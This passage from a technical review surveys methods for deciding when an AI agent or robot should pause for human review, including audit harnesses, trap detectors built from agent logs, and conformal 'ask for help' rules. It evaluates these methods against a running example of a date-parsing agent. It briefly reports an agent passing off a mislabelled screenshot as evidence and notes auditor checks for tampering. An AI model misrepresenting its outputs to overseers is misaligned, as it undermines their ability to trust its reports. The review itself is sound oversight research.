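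They compare the agent's policy with a default policy, which is the average of what the agent would do under each possible goal, weighted by how common that goal is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy departs from the default:

divergence = Σ π(a | s, g) × log₂ [π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s)]

The sum runs over the actions a, π is the policy with goal g, and π₀ is the default. In the corridor both policies go up, so the divergence is 0. If the two goals are equally common, the default turns left at the junction half the time, so an agent that always turns left when the goal is on the left has a divergence of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the goal is on the left only one time in eight, the divergence is 3 bits for a left turn and 0.19 bits for a right turn. Unusual goals therefore produce a higher divergence than routine ones, which would be useful in a review trigger.

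Goyal and colleagues argue that every state in this maze is a bottleneck under the graph-based definitions, while only the junction is a decision state. During training, they reduce the agent's reward in proportion to the divergence, so that it learns to use its goal only where the benefit outweighs the penalty. Computing the default exactly would require a list of all the goals, so they instead pass the goal through a separate part of the network and measure how much information about it gets through.

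They trained such an agent in two-room mazes, where it could see only a three-by-three patch around itself. They then used its divergence scores as an extra reward for new agents in larger mazes. With five rooms, the new agents succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for agents rewarded for curiosity and zero for agents rewarded for visiting rarely seen states. With three rooms, the simpler methods did slightly better, at 95 per cent against 90. So the network had learned to recognise decision states in mazes it had never seen, without a map, though it first needed practice on many goals in similar mazes.

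The measure would miss the two steps that matter most in the date-fixing run, even though a step where the agent consults its goal seems a natural place to ask the person who set it. The measure finds steps where an agent uses its instructions, but at step 12 the agent needed an instruction it didn't have. The maintainer's request doesn't mention the order of day and month, and the agent would probably make the same assumption under any similar request, so the divergence at that step would be close to 0. It would also be close to 0 at the last step if every task the agent receives ends with publishing a release.

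One could try something similar with a language model by comparing its likely next commands under the real request with those under a range of other requests. The result would depend on which other requests one chose. Goyal and colleagues tested their method only in mazes and measured success at reaching goals, so the number of needless stops such a trigger would cause is unknown.

### Milestones in the model's own plan

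A language model can write down the states it considers important. For the date bug, it might list "reproduce the bug", "correct the parser", "all tests pass" and "publish". This takes no graph, value function or special training. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to follow and correct an agent through milestones like these than through single actions. But if the agent also decides when it has reached each milestone, nobody checks that it is right.

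*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these jobs. A manager reads the request and a written record of progress, then writes a short contract for the next piece of work, with a goal, criteria for success and limits on what may change. An executor starts with a fresh context and works on the contract for at most 30 minutes. An auditor then inspects the result for up to five minutes. The cycle repeats up to 25 times. All three roles usually run on the same model.

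The auditor receives the executor's summary but not the transcript of its work, so it has to find its own evidence in the files, windows, logs and test results. It can't change anything relevant to the task. It marks the contract as complete, incomplete or blocked, and separately checks for tampering and for outputs that are not what they are presented as. The manager may record a requirement as completed only if a clean audit supports it. In one task, the agent saved a screenshot named after one view of a program, but it showed a different view. The auditor rejected it, and the manager ordered a new one.

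The harness has no clear state structure to work from, so it has a model write the state down as a list of requirements, outputs and verified facts. The list may not contain enough information to predict what happens next. The harness reviews the work whenever an executor finishes or runs out of time, so the number of reviews depends on how the manager divides the task.

Ma and colleagues report these success rates:

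| Benchmark | Model | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks using both the screen and the command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a subset of 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The OSWorld comparisons are uneven because the harness could use the command line and the baseline could not. The WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench results are more convincing because the same model and underlying agent, Claude Code, ran with and without the harness. But the audits may not explain the improvement, because the harness also gives each executor a fresh context and keeps a separate record, and Ma and colleagues did not test it without the auditor. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens (the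 units of text a model processes) as Claude Code alone on WeaveBench but 24 per cent fewer on Terminal-Bench, so extra computation can't fully explain the improvement either.

Claude Code alone passed about half of the WeaveBench tasks, so the audits were probably unnecessary in about half of the runs. They still used tokens, and the auditor accounted for 19 per cent of the harness's total on WeaveBench and 38 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

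The harness may also spoil work that would otherwise have gone well. In the 34-task subset, Claude Opus 4.7 completed seven tasks without the harness and twelve with it. However, it did not complete three of the original seven when using the harness, and on two of those its score fell from full marks to zero. With so few tasks, this may be due to chance or to the different tools.

The manager can ask the user for information or permission when the work requires it, but in the OSWorld tests a language model played the user. On the six tasks that needed such answers, the average score rose from 0.225 to 0.557, though none reached a full score. Ma and colleagues found that an answer sometimes did not replace older evidence in the record, so the auditor could confirm an outdated state.

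Every audit depends on the contract. In the date-fixing run, the manager might ask for a parser that reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March, with passing tests. The auditor would run the parser, see 4 March, and certify the work. It also sees the maintainer's original request, but she didn't specify a date order, so there would be no conflict to notice. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of failure on tasks with hidden criteria, where a misread contract can lead to a "confidently verified wrong answer". Success on Terminal-Bench fell from 19 of 24 trials to 16 on data-science tasks, and from 11 of 12 to 9 on mathematics tasks.

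The maintainer could read the list of milestones before the agent starts, when a correction would save the most work. But she would have to notice what is missing, and in Huang and colleagues' Pong study, people reacted much less to a missing critical state than to a wrong move. The agent's list omits "find out which number is the day", though nothing on it is wrong.

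## State graphs rebuilt from the logs of language-model agents

A model that lists its own milestones can allow only for the dangers it knows about. Logs of earlier runs also show where agents went wrong unexpectedly, but they record a sequence of commands and outputs without marking where one state ends and another begins. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that groups similar steps from many runs and marks the groups that failing runs tend to visit.

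TraceGraph uses 7,329 runs on 427 tasks. The tasks include repairing software, working at a command line, searching the web and using software interfaces under a written policy. Five language models each attempted every task up to about four times, for an average of 17 runs per task. TraceGraph combines all the runs on a task into one graph, regardless of which model produced them.

### From log entries to a graph

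TraceGraph reduces each step to a set of keys that record the tool, the kind of action (such as an edit or a search), the family of shell command, the file, and whether the step falls in the first, middle or last third of the run. Other keys record patterns in the first 2,000 characters of the output, such as a failed test, a timeout or a missing file. The keys leave out the content of edits and the agent's reasoning.

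The program then compares steps by their keys:

similarity = (total weight of the keys both steps have) / (total weight of the keys either step has)

Without the weights, this is the Jaccard index, a common measure of the overlap between two sets. The weights make rare keys count more, because two steps that hit the same error in the same file have more in common than two steps that merely both read something.

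Suppose two steps both use the shell to edit dates.py, but one gets an error and the other succeeds. The keys have invented weights of 0.5 for using the shell, 1 for an edit, 2 for dates.py, 2.5 for an error and 1 for a success. The steps share the first three keys, which weigh 3.5 out of a total of 7, so their similarity is 0.5.

The program joins two steps with an edge if each is among the six steps most similar to the other. It then divides the graph into biconnected components, which stay connected if any single node is removed. Components meet at articulation points, and removing one of these nodes disconnects the graph. In the seven-node graph of the two rooms, the triangles A-B-C and E-F-G are biconnected components, and C, D and E are articulation points.

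Edges in TraceGraph join steps that look alike, so its articulation points are not bottleneck states. In the gridworld, where edges are possible moves, an agent must pass through D to reach the other room. But an agent in TraceGraph can stop reading a file and run the tests, and so move from one component to another, without passing through the articulation point that joins them. Pausing at every articulation point would therefore not catch every run, and Menger's theorem does not guarantee that a run passes through any of them.

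### Cores and traps

Up to this point the program has not used the results of the runs. It now gives each component, or block, a score:

score = (successful visitors + ½) / (all visitors + 1) − average success rate for the task

The visitors are the runs that enter the block. Suppose half of all runs at a task succeed. If eight runs visit a block and one succeeds, the score is 1.5/9 − 0.5, or about −0.33. If only one run visits and it fails, the score is 0.5/2 − 0.5 = −0.25. Without the ½ added to the successes and the 1 added to the visitors, that single failure would give the block the lowest possible score, −0.5.

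The program then spreads the scores between neighbouring blocks, which lowers the score of a block whose neighbours are associated with failure. It labels blocks in the top quarter of the positive scores "productive cores" and those in the bottom quarter of the negative scores "traps".

Whether a block counts as a trap depends on how runs do on the rest of the task. If 90 per cent of runs at an easy task succeed, a block may count as a trap even though 70 per cent of the runs that pass through it succeed. Because traps are defined by the results of the runs, the fact that failing runs visit them is not a new finding. Nian and colleagues therefore present the map as a description of past runs, not as a predictor of new ones.

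### Whether the map makes sense to people

Two annotators from the project judged whether paired steps were similar, without knowing the model or the result. Of the pairs they were sure about, they called 84.8 per cent of those from the same component similar, compared with 40.2 per cent of those from different components. The gap was widest, at 89 percentage points, on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in open-source projects. It was 25 points on command-line tasks.

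The annotators also looked at 100 places where a run crossed an articulation point. They saw at least a minor change of strategy or phase in 82 of them, 4.6 times the rate for random pairs of consecutive steps.

This agreement is partly built in, because the annotators were instructed to judge by the action, observation, tool, file and phase, which the keys also record. A change of phase also doesn't by itself justify calling a reviewer. In one case, the agent read a script that collects data and then opened the script that runs the whole pipeline. The annotator called this a clear change of phase, but a reviewer would have had nothing to correct.

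Traps look more promising as stopping points, though the annotators' judgments of them were mixed. They rated 16 per cent of trap blocks as productive progress, compared with 34 per cent of core blocks, but they rated 36 per cent of trap blocks as exploration. In one of these, the agent was reading scattered parts of a single file without settling on a fix. Most agents have to explore unfamiliar code before they can repair it, and some look in the wrong place first, so stopping at every trap would interrupt a good deal of ordinary work.

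### The trap detector on live runs

Nian and colleagues used the map to build a detector. It stores the keys of steps in traps and of steps that tend to lead to success, then compares each step of a new run with both sets. It fires if the step's similarity to the closest trap step is at least 0.35 and exceeds its similarity to the closest successful step by at least 0.03. The step must also mention a file and involve an edit or a submission. The detector fires at most once per run.

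A threshold of 0.35 is loose enough that the two edits of dates.py would easily match each other, although one failed and the other didn't. Only the comparison with successful steps can keep the detector from treating them alike.

The test, which involved no human review, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, and three models that had not contributed to the map. When the detector fired, the software saved the agent's files and conversation and ran three continuations from that point. One left the agent alone, another raised the temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more varied) from 0.6 to 0.9, and the third added a note telling the agent to reread the error, make one small change, and discard the change if the evidence didn't support it.

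| Runs in which the detector fired | Left alone | Higher temperature | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 214 runs | 29.4% solved | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1, 196 runs | 48.0% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 206 runs | 44.7% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| All three models, 616 runs | 40.4% | 43.5% | 42.9% |
| The 96 issues on which it fired for all three models | 41.0% | 44.8% | 43.8% |

The detector fired on 39 to 43 per cent of the issues, depending on the model. The true share may be higher, because these figures count only runs with all three continuations complete. If it had fired independently for each model, it would have fired for all three models on about 35 issues. It fired for all three on 96, so some issues seem to trigger it whichever model is working on them.

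Nian and colleagues don't report a rate of needless stops, but a good estimate from the column for agents left alone is that about 40 per cent of the stops came in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Raising the temperature solved a net 19 extra issues in 616 runs, or one for every 32 stops. Over all 1,500 attempts by the three models, the gain was about 1.3 percentage points. If a person did no better than the higher temperature and spent two minutes on each stop, each extra solution would take about an hour of reviewing. That may still be worthwhile, and a person might do much better.

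The gain from the higher temperature is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 5.9 points over all 616 runs, and from 0.0 to 8.0 points on the 96 shared issues. Those issues are part of the same data, so they don't provide independent confirmation. The higher temperature was also the better of two policies, and the best policy varies by model.

A bigger problem for choosing stopping points is that the experiment only compares different continuations from the same step, so raising the temperature at a randomly chosen edit might have helped just as much. There is also no success rate for runs the detector didn't flag, so it's unclear whether the flagged runs were more likely to fail.

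A stop can do harm. GLM-5.1 solved an issue in the Django web framework when left alone, but with the note it focused on the example in front of it. Its fix worked for that example but broke a related case and three tests that had passed before. On an issue in the xarray library, the same model produced no fix when left alone and a correct one with either intervention.

### Traps an agent can leave, and traps it can't

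Nian and colleagues chose SWE-bench for this test because agents often recover there. Successful runs visited traps about as often as failing runs did. The difference was 6.5 percentage points in the unexpected direction, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But successful runs were 11 points more likely to later move from a trap to a core. A coding agent can usually undo a bad edit and use a failed test to locate the problem.

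On τ²-bench, where agents use software interfaces under a written policy, successful runs visited traps 40 percentage points less often than failing runs. They were only 3 points more likely to recover from one, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Nian and colleagues suggest that changes to records and protocol mistakes are hard to undo in such tasks. For example, rereading an error message doesn't reverse a refund sent to the wrong customer.

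Visiting a trap is a weak predictor of how a run will end on SWE-bench and a much stronger sign of failure on τ²-bench. But there is still time to help on SWE-bench, whereas on τ²-bench the damage may already be done. The date-fixing run contains both situations, since the maintainer can repair anything the agent does up to step 99 but not the release at step 100.

Trajectory Graph Copilot is designed to detect errors in an agent's proposed action before it runs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, build a graph in which the nodes are actions and the edges carry the observations between them. A graph neural network, which updates its description of each node from the node's neighbours, then labels the proposed action. The labels cover errors such as repeating an action or attempting one before its preconditions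 hold. If the label indicates an error, the agent has to reconsider.

The tests covered four environments, mostly text-based simulations, with three models in each. The labels were right 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 68 per cent for a simple classifier that uses the words in the log and no graph. Accuracy doesn't measure how often the system warns about a sound action, so the rate of needless stops is unknown. Zheng and colleagues report that the share of tasks the agents completed rose by 14.69 per cent on average.

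That improvement is weaker evidence for the graph than it looks. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, agents also improved when GPT-4o supplied the warnings, even though it labelled only about a third of the actions correctly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's comments may have been useful even when its labels were wrong. Being told to reconsider may help at many steps. If so, a better result after a stop doesn't show that the stop came at the right step, and this applies to TraceGraph's result too.

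### When two situations count as the same

All of these graphs depend on someone deciding which differences to ignore. Suppose the logs contain ten runs at the date bug. Four agents put the day first and succeeded, six put the month first and failed, and all ten reached the point where their own tests passed. Three definitions of "the same state" give three different graphs at that point:

| Two situations are the same if | Nodes in the graph | What the graph gives for a new run |
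|---|---|---|
| The agent has edited the same file and its tests pass | One, with ten runs | A 40% success rate, whichever date order the agent chose |
| Their whole histories are identical | Ten, with one run each | No match |
| The agent has edited the same file, its tests pass, and they treat the same number as the day | Two, with four runs and six | A 100% or 0% success rate |

Merging too many states hides the one difference that decides the outcome, while merging too few leaves ten separate paths that give no information about an eleventh. The definition in the last row works, but only someone who already knows that date order matters would think of it, and a maintainer who knew that could have put it in her request. TraceGraph's keys describe the tool, the file and whether the tests passed, so they would produce a graph like the one in the first row.

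Deciding whether two states are the same is easier in a simulation that outputs its state as text. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, merge runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They treat two states as the same if the environment's text for them is identical. More than 60 per cent of steps share a state with at least one other step, so even in these simulations a sizeable minority may have no match for comparison.

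These graphs are used to train agents by crediting individual steps, but the method could also help a supervisor find decisive steps. It works backwards from the results and gives each state the average value of what the agents did from there, with a small discount for delay. A step earns credit if it leads to a state of higher value. In one task, an agent had to put two kettles in a cabinet and had already placed one. The value rose sharply if the agent went to a stove burner, where it found the second kettle, but fell if it returned to the worktop where it had found the first.

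In the ten runs with the date bug, the state in which the agent reads "03/04/2026" would have a value of about 0.4. Choosing the day first would raise the value to nearly 1, and choosing the month first would drop it to 0. Step 12 would stand out because these values come from the runs' results. It didn't stand out when the agent estimated the values itself, because those estimates came from its beliefs. But this works only if some runs got the date order right and the logs record which releases turned out to be wrong. If the agent had put the month first in all ten runs, every state would have a value of 0 and no step would stand out.

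*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) also joins runs at shared states to train agents. In its example, two shoppers reach the same product page with the same options selected. Then one fails and the other completes the purchase. The join shows that the failed shopper's earlier steps were sound. *RewardFlow* values a state by its shortest recorded distance to success, reducing the value by a constant factor for each step.

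Valuing a state by its distance from success is risky for supervision. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a state two steps from success is worth 0.81 even if nine out of ten runs fail from there, because one run succeeded. Averaging the outcomes of all the runs would reveal the danger. The measure can also undervalue a state. A state with no recorded route to success gets a value of 0, although the agent may have found a good route that no earlier run took. A trigger that stops the agent whenever the value falls to 0 could therefore interrupt a sound new approach.

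The graph's signal also worked poorly on its own in training. In one ALFWorld comparison, agents trained only on that signal succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for agents trained only on final results and 75.5 per cent for agents trained on both.

### Matching by meaning

Web searches don't come with a description of the state, and the same facts can appear in different words. For these tasks, both training methods convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merge two states if their embeddings are similar enough. The usual threshold is a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

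Feng and colleagues tried thresholds for merging states from 0.80 to 1.00, and the trained agents' accuracy stayed between 43.8 and 45.0 per cent. This is reassuring for training, where the final results also guide the agent and can make up for bad merges, but it doesn't show that any of the thresholds merges the right states. A supervisor who stops an agent because of one match can't rely on final results to make up for a bad one. For example, "published to the test registry" could be matched with "published to the public registry" if their embeddings are close enough.

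Before merging actions, Zheng and colleagues remove words and numbers that they consider meaningless, but these details can matter. In the task with the kettles, going to stove burner 4 leads to a kettle and going to stove burner 1 doesn't, yet removing the numbers makes them the same action.

*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third option, defining the state by hand for each environment. In WebShop, two agents are in the same state if they are looking at the same page and product with the same options selected, and have opened the same pages. In AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps through code, they must have made the same successful changes in the same order and read the same information. For a coding agent, the AppWorld rule would be nearly as strict as comparing whole histories.

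*GraphACM* merges ten runs of one task into a state graph and measures how often the agents choose the same action in the same state. In an ALFWorld task about putting away a salt shaker, the graph reduces 60 actions to 11 states and 14 edges. In the starting state, five agents look around and five go straight to a worktop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 choose the same action, so the state scores 0.44, the lowest in the graph. All ten runs succeeded anyway, so pausing each one at the state with the most disagreement would have led to ten unnecessary reviews.

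Average agreement over a whole task is related to success. Between a task that the agent usually completes and one that it usually fails, the first has the higher average agreement about 81 per cent of the time. The link is weaker in WebShop, where agents sometimes fail the same way in every run. Similarly, if all ten agents put the month first, they would agree perfectly at step 12.

The experiments in *GraphACM* also show that matching can be too strict or too loose. One rival method compares only whole runs and treats two as different if a single action differs. It scored between 48 and 53 per cent on AppWorld, where guessing would give 50. *GraphACM* scored between 75 and 88 per cent there.

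Matching actions by name alone made results worse in ALFWorld, where the score with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 91 to 81 per cent. "Go to" accounts for 41 to 60 per cent of the steps in that environment and is not very informative without the destination. The same change helped slightly on AppWorld, because its 173 to 227 different commands are already specific and their details often vary for trivial reasons. The right level of detail therefore has to be found separately for each kind of task.

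### Tasks that nobody has run before

The maintainer has only one run of the agent on one bug. *GraphACM* needs ten runs of the same task, and Yao and colleagues use eight, or five for searches. She could let the agent try the bug ten times in a copy of the repository, but it can't practice publishing to the real registry. Once she has ten finished attempts, she may learn more from comparing the patches than from a graph of how the agent wrote them.

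Rare failures, like rare shortcuts, may not appear in the logs. If an agent makes a certain mistake in one run out of 50, 17 independent runs have a 71 per cent chance of not including it, in which case the graph will not mark that state as a trap.

TraceGraph's detector partly solves this by matching steps instead of whole tasks. The original collection's 747 SWE-bench runs, with up to 20 per issue, cover only about 40 issues, yet the detector found matches on hundreds. But the new issues came from the same 12 public repositories, so many of the file names had probably appeared in the original runs. In a private repository, the file keys would match nothing. The detector would then have only descriptions such as "an edit after an error" to match on, and these fit almost every coding run, good or bad.

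## Robots that ask for help when several options remain plausible

A new task has no earlier runs to match, but the model controlling the agent still gives some next actions a higher probability than others. If two of them look plausible, it may be a good moment to ask a person. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a rule with a statistical guarantee, in a system called KnowNo. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a method that to their knowledge nobody had applied to planning with a language model before.

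In KnowNo's main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo gives a language model the instruction and a text description of the objects, and the model writes four different next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and asks the model for the letter of the correct option. It uses the probabilities of the five letters to measure uncertainty. The probability of a whole written action would be a worse measure, because longer sentences get lower probabilities.

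KnowNo needs a text description that includes whatever matters for the choice, such as the fact that one bowl is metal, but it doesn't need a state graph.

### Conformal prediction

The model's probabilities may be badly wrong. For example, it might assign a probability of 90 per cent to answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction accounts for this by checking the model on tasks with known answers.

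People first label the right option in N calibration tasks. Each task gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. The designer chooses a tolerated failure rate ε and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

On a new task, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks a person to choose if several remain.

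Suppose there are nine calibration tasks, in which the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. If ε is 20 per cent, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. With these invented numbers, it would handle three new tasks as follows:

| Task | Most probable options | Options kept | Result |
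|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl in the microwave | Plastic bowl 0.50, metal bowl 0.35 | Both | The robot asks |
| Put the apple in the drawer | Top drawer 0.80, middle drawer 0.12 | Top drawer | The robot acts |
| Throw the can away | Landfill bin 0.75, recycling bin 0.15 | Landfill bin | The robot acts, wrongly |

The method limits how often confident mistakes like the last one happen, but doesn't rule them out. If the new task comes from the same source as the nine calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the robot keeps the right option. This holds however poor the model is. A worse model has higher scores, which lower the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

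The method guarantees that the robot keeps the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over the draw of the calibration tasks and the new task. A robot calibrated only once could miss this target if the draw is unlucky. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 calibration tasks and a stricter cut-off, chosen to give a 99 per cent chance that the calibrated robot meets its target. For a target of 85 per cent, they calibrate for about 89 per cent.

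This guarantees success only if the person chooses correctly whenever the right option is on the list and the robot can carry out the choice. The list must also contain a right option, so the fifth option is "an option not listed here". If none of the four written actions is right, the person chooses the fifth option and supplies the action. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over tasks, so a robot that meets an 85 per cent target could still fail every time on one rare kind of task.

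### Several steps in a row

Errors compound over a run of several steps, and each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by treating a whole run as one calibration example, scored by the lowest probability the model gives the right option at any step. A run with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 0.4. The robot applies the threshold calculated from these scores at every step of a new run. With probability at least 1 − ε, the right option stays on the list throughout.

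In the calibration runs, the actions before each step are all correct. This is enough for the proof because a new run resembles them until its first mistake, and then it counts as a failure even if the agent notices the mistake and repairs it. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after a mistake.

Long runs also make the threshold very low. If a run has 100 independent steps and the right option should stay on the list at every step in 85 per cent of runs, it can fall below the threshold only about once in 600 steps. At such a low threshold, wrong options will often stay on the list too, and the robot will keep asking for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later planner with a fine-tuned language model, uses the same worst-step rule.

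### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation, where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to vague instructions such as "put some blocks in the green bowl". They ran 200 trials for each method in each of three settings, with a target of 85 per cent, and KnowNo came closest to it overall. They also compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a chosen level.

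They then tested physical robots on two kinds of task. One robot sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, but the planner had information about only some of those tastes. Another handled objects in an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted Simple Set so that it would choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help |
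|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy foods, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of runs |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of runs |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of runs |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than its target because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the robot sometimes failed to carry that action out. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, which was biased towards options labelled D and E, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time, but it had to ask for help in 86 per cent of tasks.

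Between about 43 and 63 per cent of the kitchen robot's requests for help were needless, because its first choice was already right. The robot asked for help 67 times per 100 tasks. Without help, it chose wrongly in 38 of 100 tasks, so at least 29 of the requests were needless. Help raised the number of right plans by 25, so at most 42 were needless. These figures assume that the tasks were equally hard with and without help. Some of the right first choices would have been lucky guesses between two equally plausible bowls, and no method can identify those in advance.

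Ren and colleagues don't compare KnowNo with asking at random, but the kitchen figures allow a rough estimate. A robot that asked in a random 67 per cent of tasks, and always got the right answer, would choose the right plan in 62 + 0.67 × 38, or about 87 per cent of tasks, and KnowNo did no better. The comparison slightly favours random asking, because KnowNo's helper sees a shortened list and halts the task if the right option is missing. A similar calculation for the toy foods gives 71 per cent for random asking against KnowNo's 76, a small difference for 50 runs. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so asking was rarely a waste. KnowNo's choice of when to ask should matter more when most steps are easy.

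A robot can ask people for help less often if its software consults a second model first. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this when translating a robot's instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "pick up the box, then put it in storage". A language model writes the formula one piece at a time. If several options for a piece remain plausible, the software puts the same question to a second model and keeps only the options on both models' lists. It asks the user only if more than one option remains.

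This reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5 to 4 per cent. The system estimates probabilities by asking a model the same question several times and counting the answers, so it doesn't need a fixed list of options.

A second model can also settle a question it should have left to the user. In the date-fixing run, the first model might consider both date orders plausible, while the second accepts only "month first". The software would then go ahead without asking the maintainer. Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that their method's success rate still holds across tasks under the usual assumptions, but that rate allows for some failures, and her task could be one of them.

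### Novelty and risk within a budget

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates a robot's uncertainty about what an instruction means from its uncertainty about whether it has the skill to follow it. A short answer can clear up an ambiguous instruction, but it won't give the robot a skill it lacks, such as gripping a bowl.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for robots that lack the skill for a task to hand control to a person. The robot learns by imitating the person, who takes over when either novelty or risk is high. To estimate novelty, the software trains several versions of the robot's policy on different random samples of the person's demonstrations, then measures how much the versions' proposed movements differ. Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of reaching the goal, with later successes counting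 for less.

A robot that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations won't ask at places that are familiar but difficult, such as the point where it threads a ring over a peg. Hoque and colleagues call these places bottlenecks because they leave little room for error. The term doesn't imply that every route passes through them.

The supervisor sets a budget, such as handoffs at 1 per cent of steps. The software then sets one threshold for novelty and another for risk, each at the level that 1 per cent of previously visited states exceed. Because either signal can trigger a handoff, the total can be nearly double the budget. In the ring task, novelty caused handoffs at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed movements are close to the person's own and the risk is below its median, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

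KnowNo fixes the failure rate and lets the number of requests vary. ThriftyDAgger fixes the approximate number of handoffs and promises nothing about failures.

The robot began the ring task with 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps with handoffs. Hoque and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to hand over:

| Rule for handoffs | Success alone after training | Success with handoffs | Handoffs per successful run |
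|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |
| A person watches and decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 |

The full method and the novelty-only version stopped about equally often, so comparing them is close to a test of which stops were better chosen. But the difference between 20 and 18 successes is too small to show which were better, and the two robots had learned from different handoffs. The full method's robot could succeed alone in 73 per cent of runs, yet its successful runs averaged more than one handoff, so many of those handoffs were probably unnecessary.

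The benefit was clearer when people had other work to do. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they took control 7.9 times on average, the robots completed 9.2 tasks, and people found 33 pairs of cards. With SafeDAgger, an older method, they were called 22.1 times and the robots completed only 3 tasks. When people had no card game and watched all three robots to decide when to step in, they took control 10.6 times and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. Evidently, people who have to watch several robots at once can be worse than a program at choosing when to step in.

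ThriftyDAgger needs measurements of the robot's situation, such as joint angles or a camera image, and a reliable check of whether the robot has reached the goal. In the date-fixing run, the obvious check is whether the agent's own tests pass. They do, so a risk estimate trained on that check would be low just before the agent publishes the wrong date order.

### Robots without a list of options

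Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands, in some cases as a sequence of tokens. The model produces no options for a person to choose from, and an error can build up as the gripper drifts from its target.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, used the probabilities of these tokens to predict when a robot needed help. They trained a small neural network to make this prediction for each step, using four signals computed from the probabilities of the step's tokens. One signal is entropy, which is low when a single token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. They trained one version of the network on an annotator's labels for every step, and another only on whether each run succeeded. They also tried conformal thresholds, calibrated to miss at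 most 20 per cent of the steps where the robot needed help.

These are the average results on familiar tasks, measured against the step labels:

| Method | Steps judged correctly | Alarms at steps that needed help | Steps needing help that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on step labels | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| Network trained on results of runs | 76% | 85% | 19% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 48% | 32% | 82% |

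The conformal threshold missed 18 per cent of the steps that needed help, which was within its guaranteed limit. About two-thirds of its alarms were false, because the guarantee doesn't limit needless stops. In runs of about 15 steps, the network trained on step labels raised 0.71 false alarms per successful run, compared with 0.12 for the network trained on results. Karli and colleagues compared alarms with labels, so their results don't show how many failing runs a person could have saved.

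A designer can use conformal prediction to limit false alarms instead. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest smoothed warning score from each successful run in a set, then sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs would exceed it. This method needs no examples of failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect a failure.

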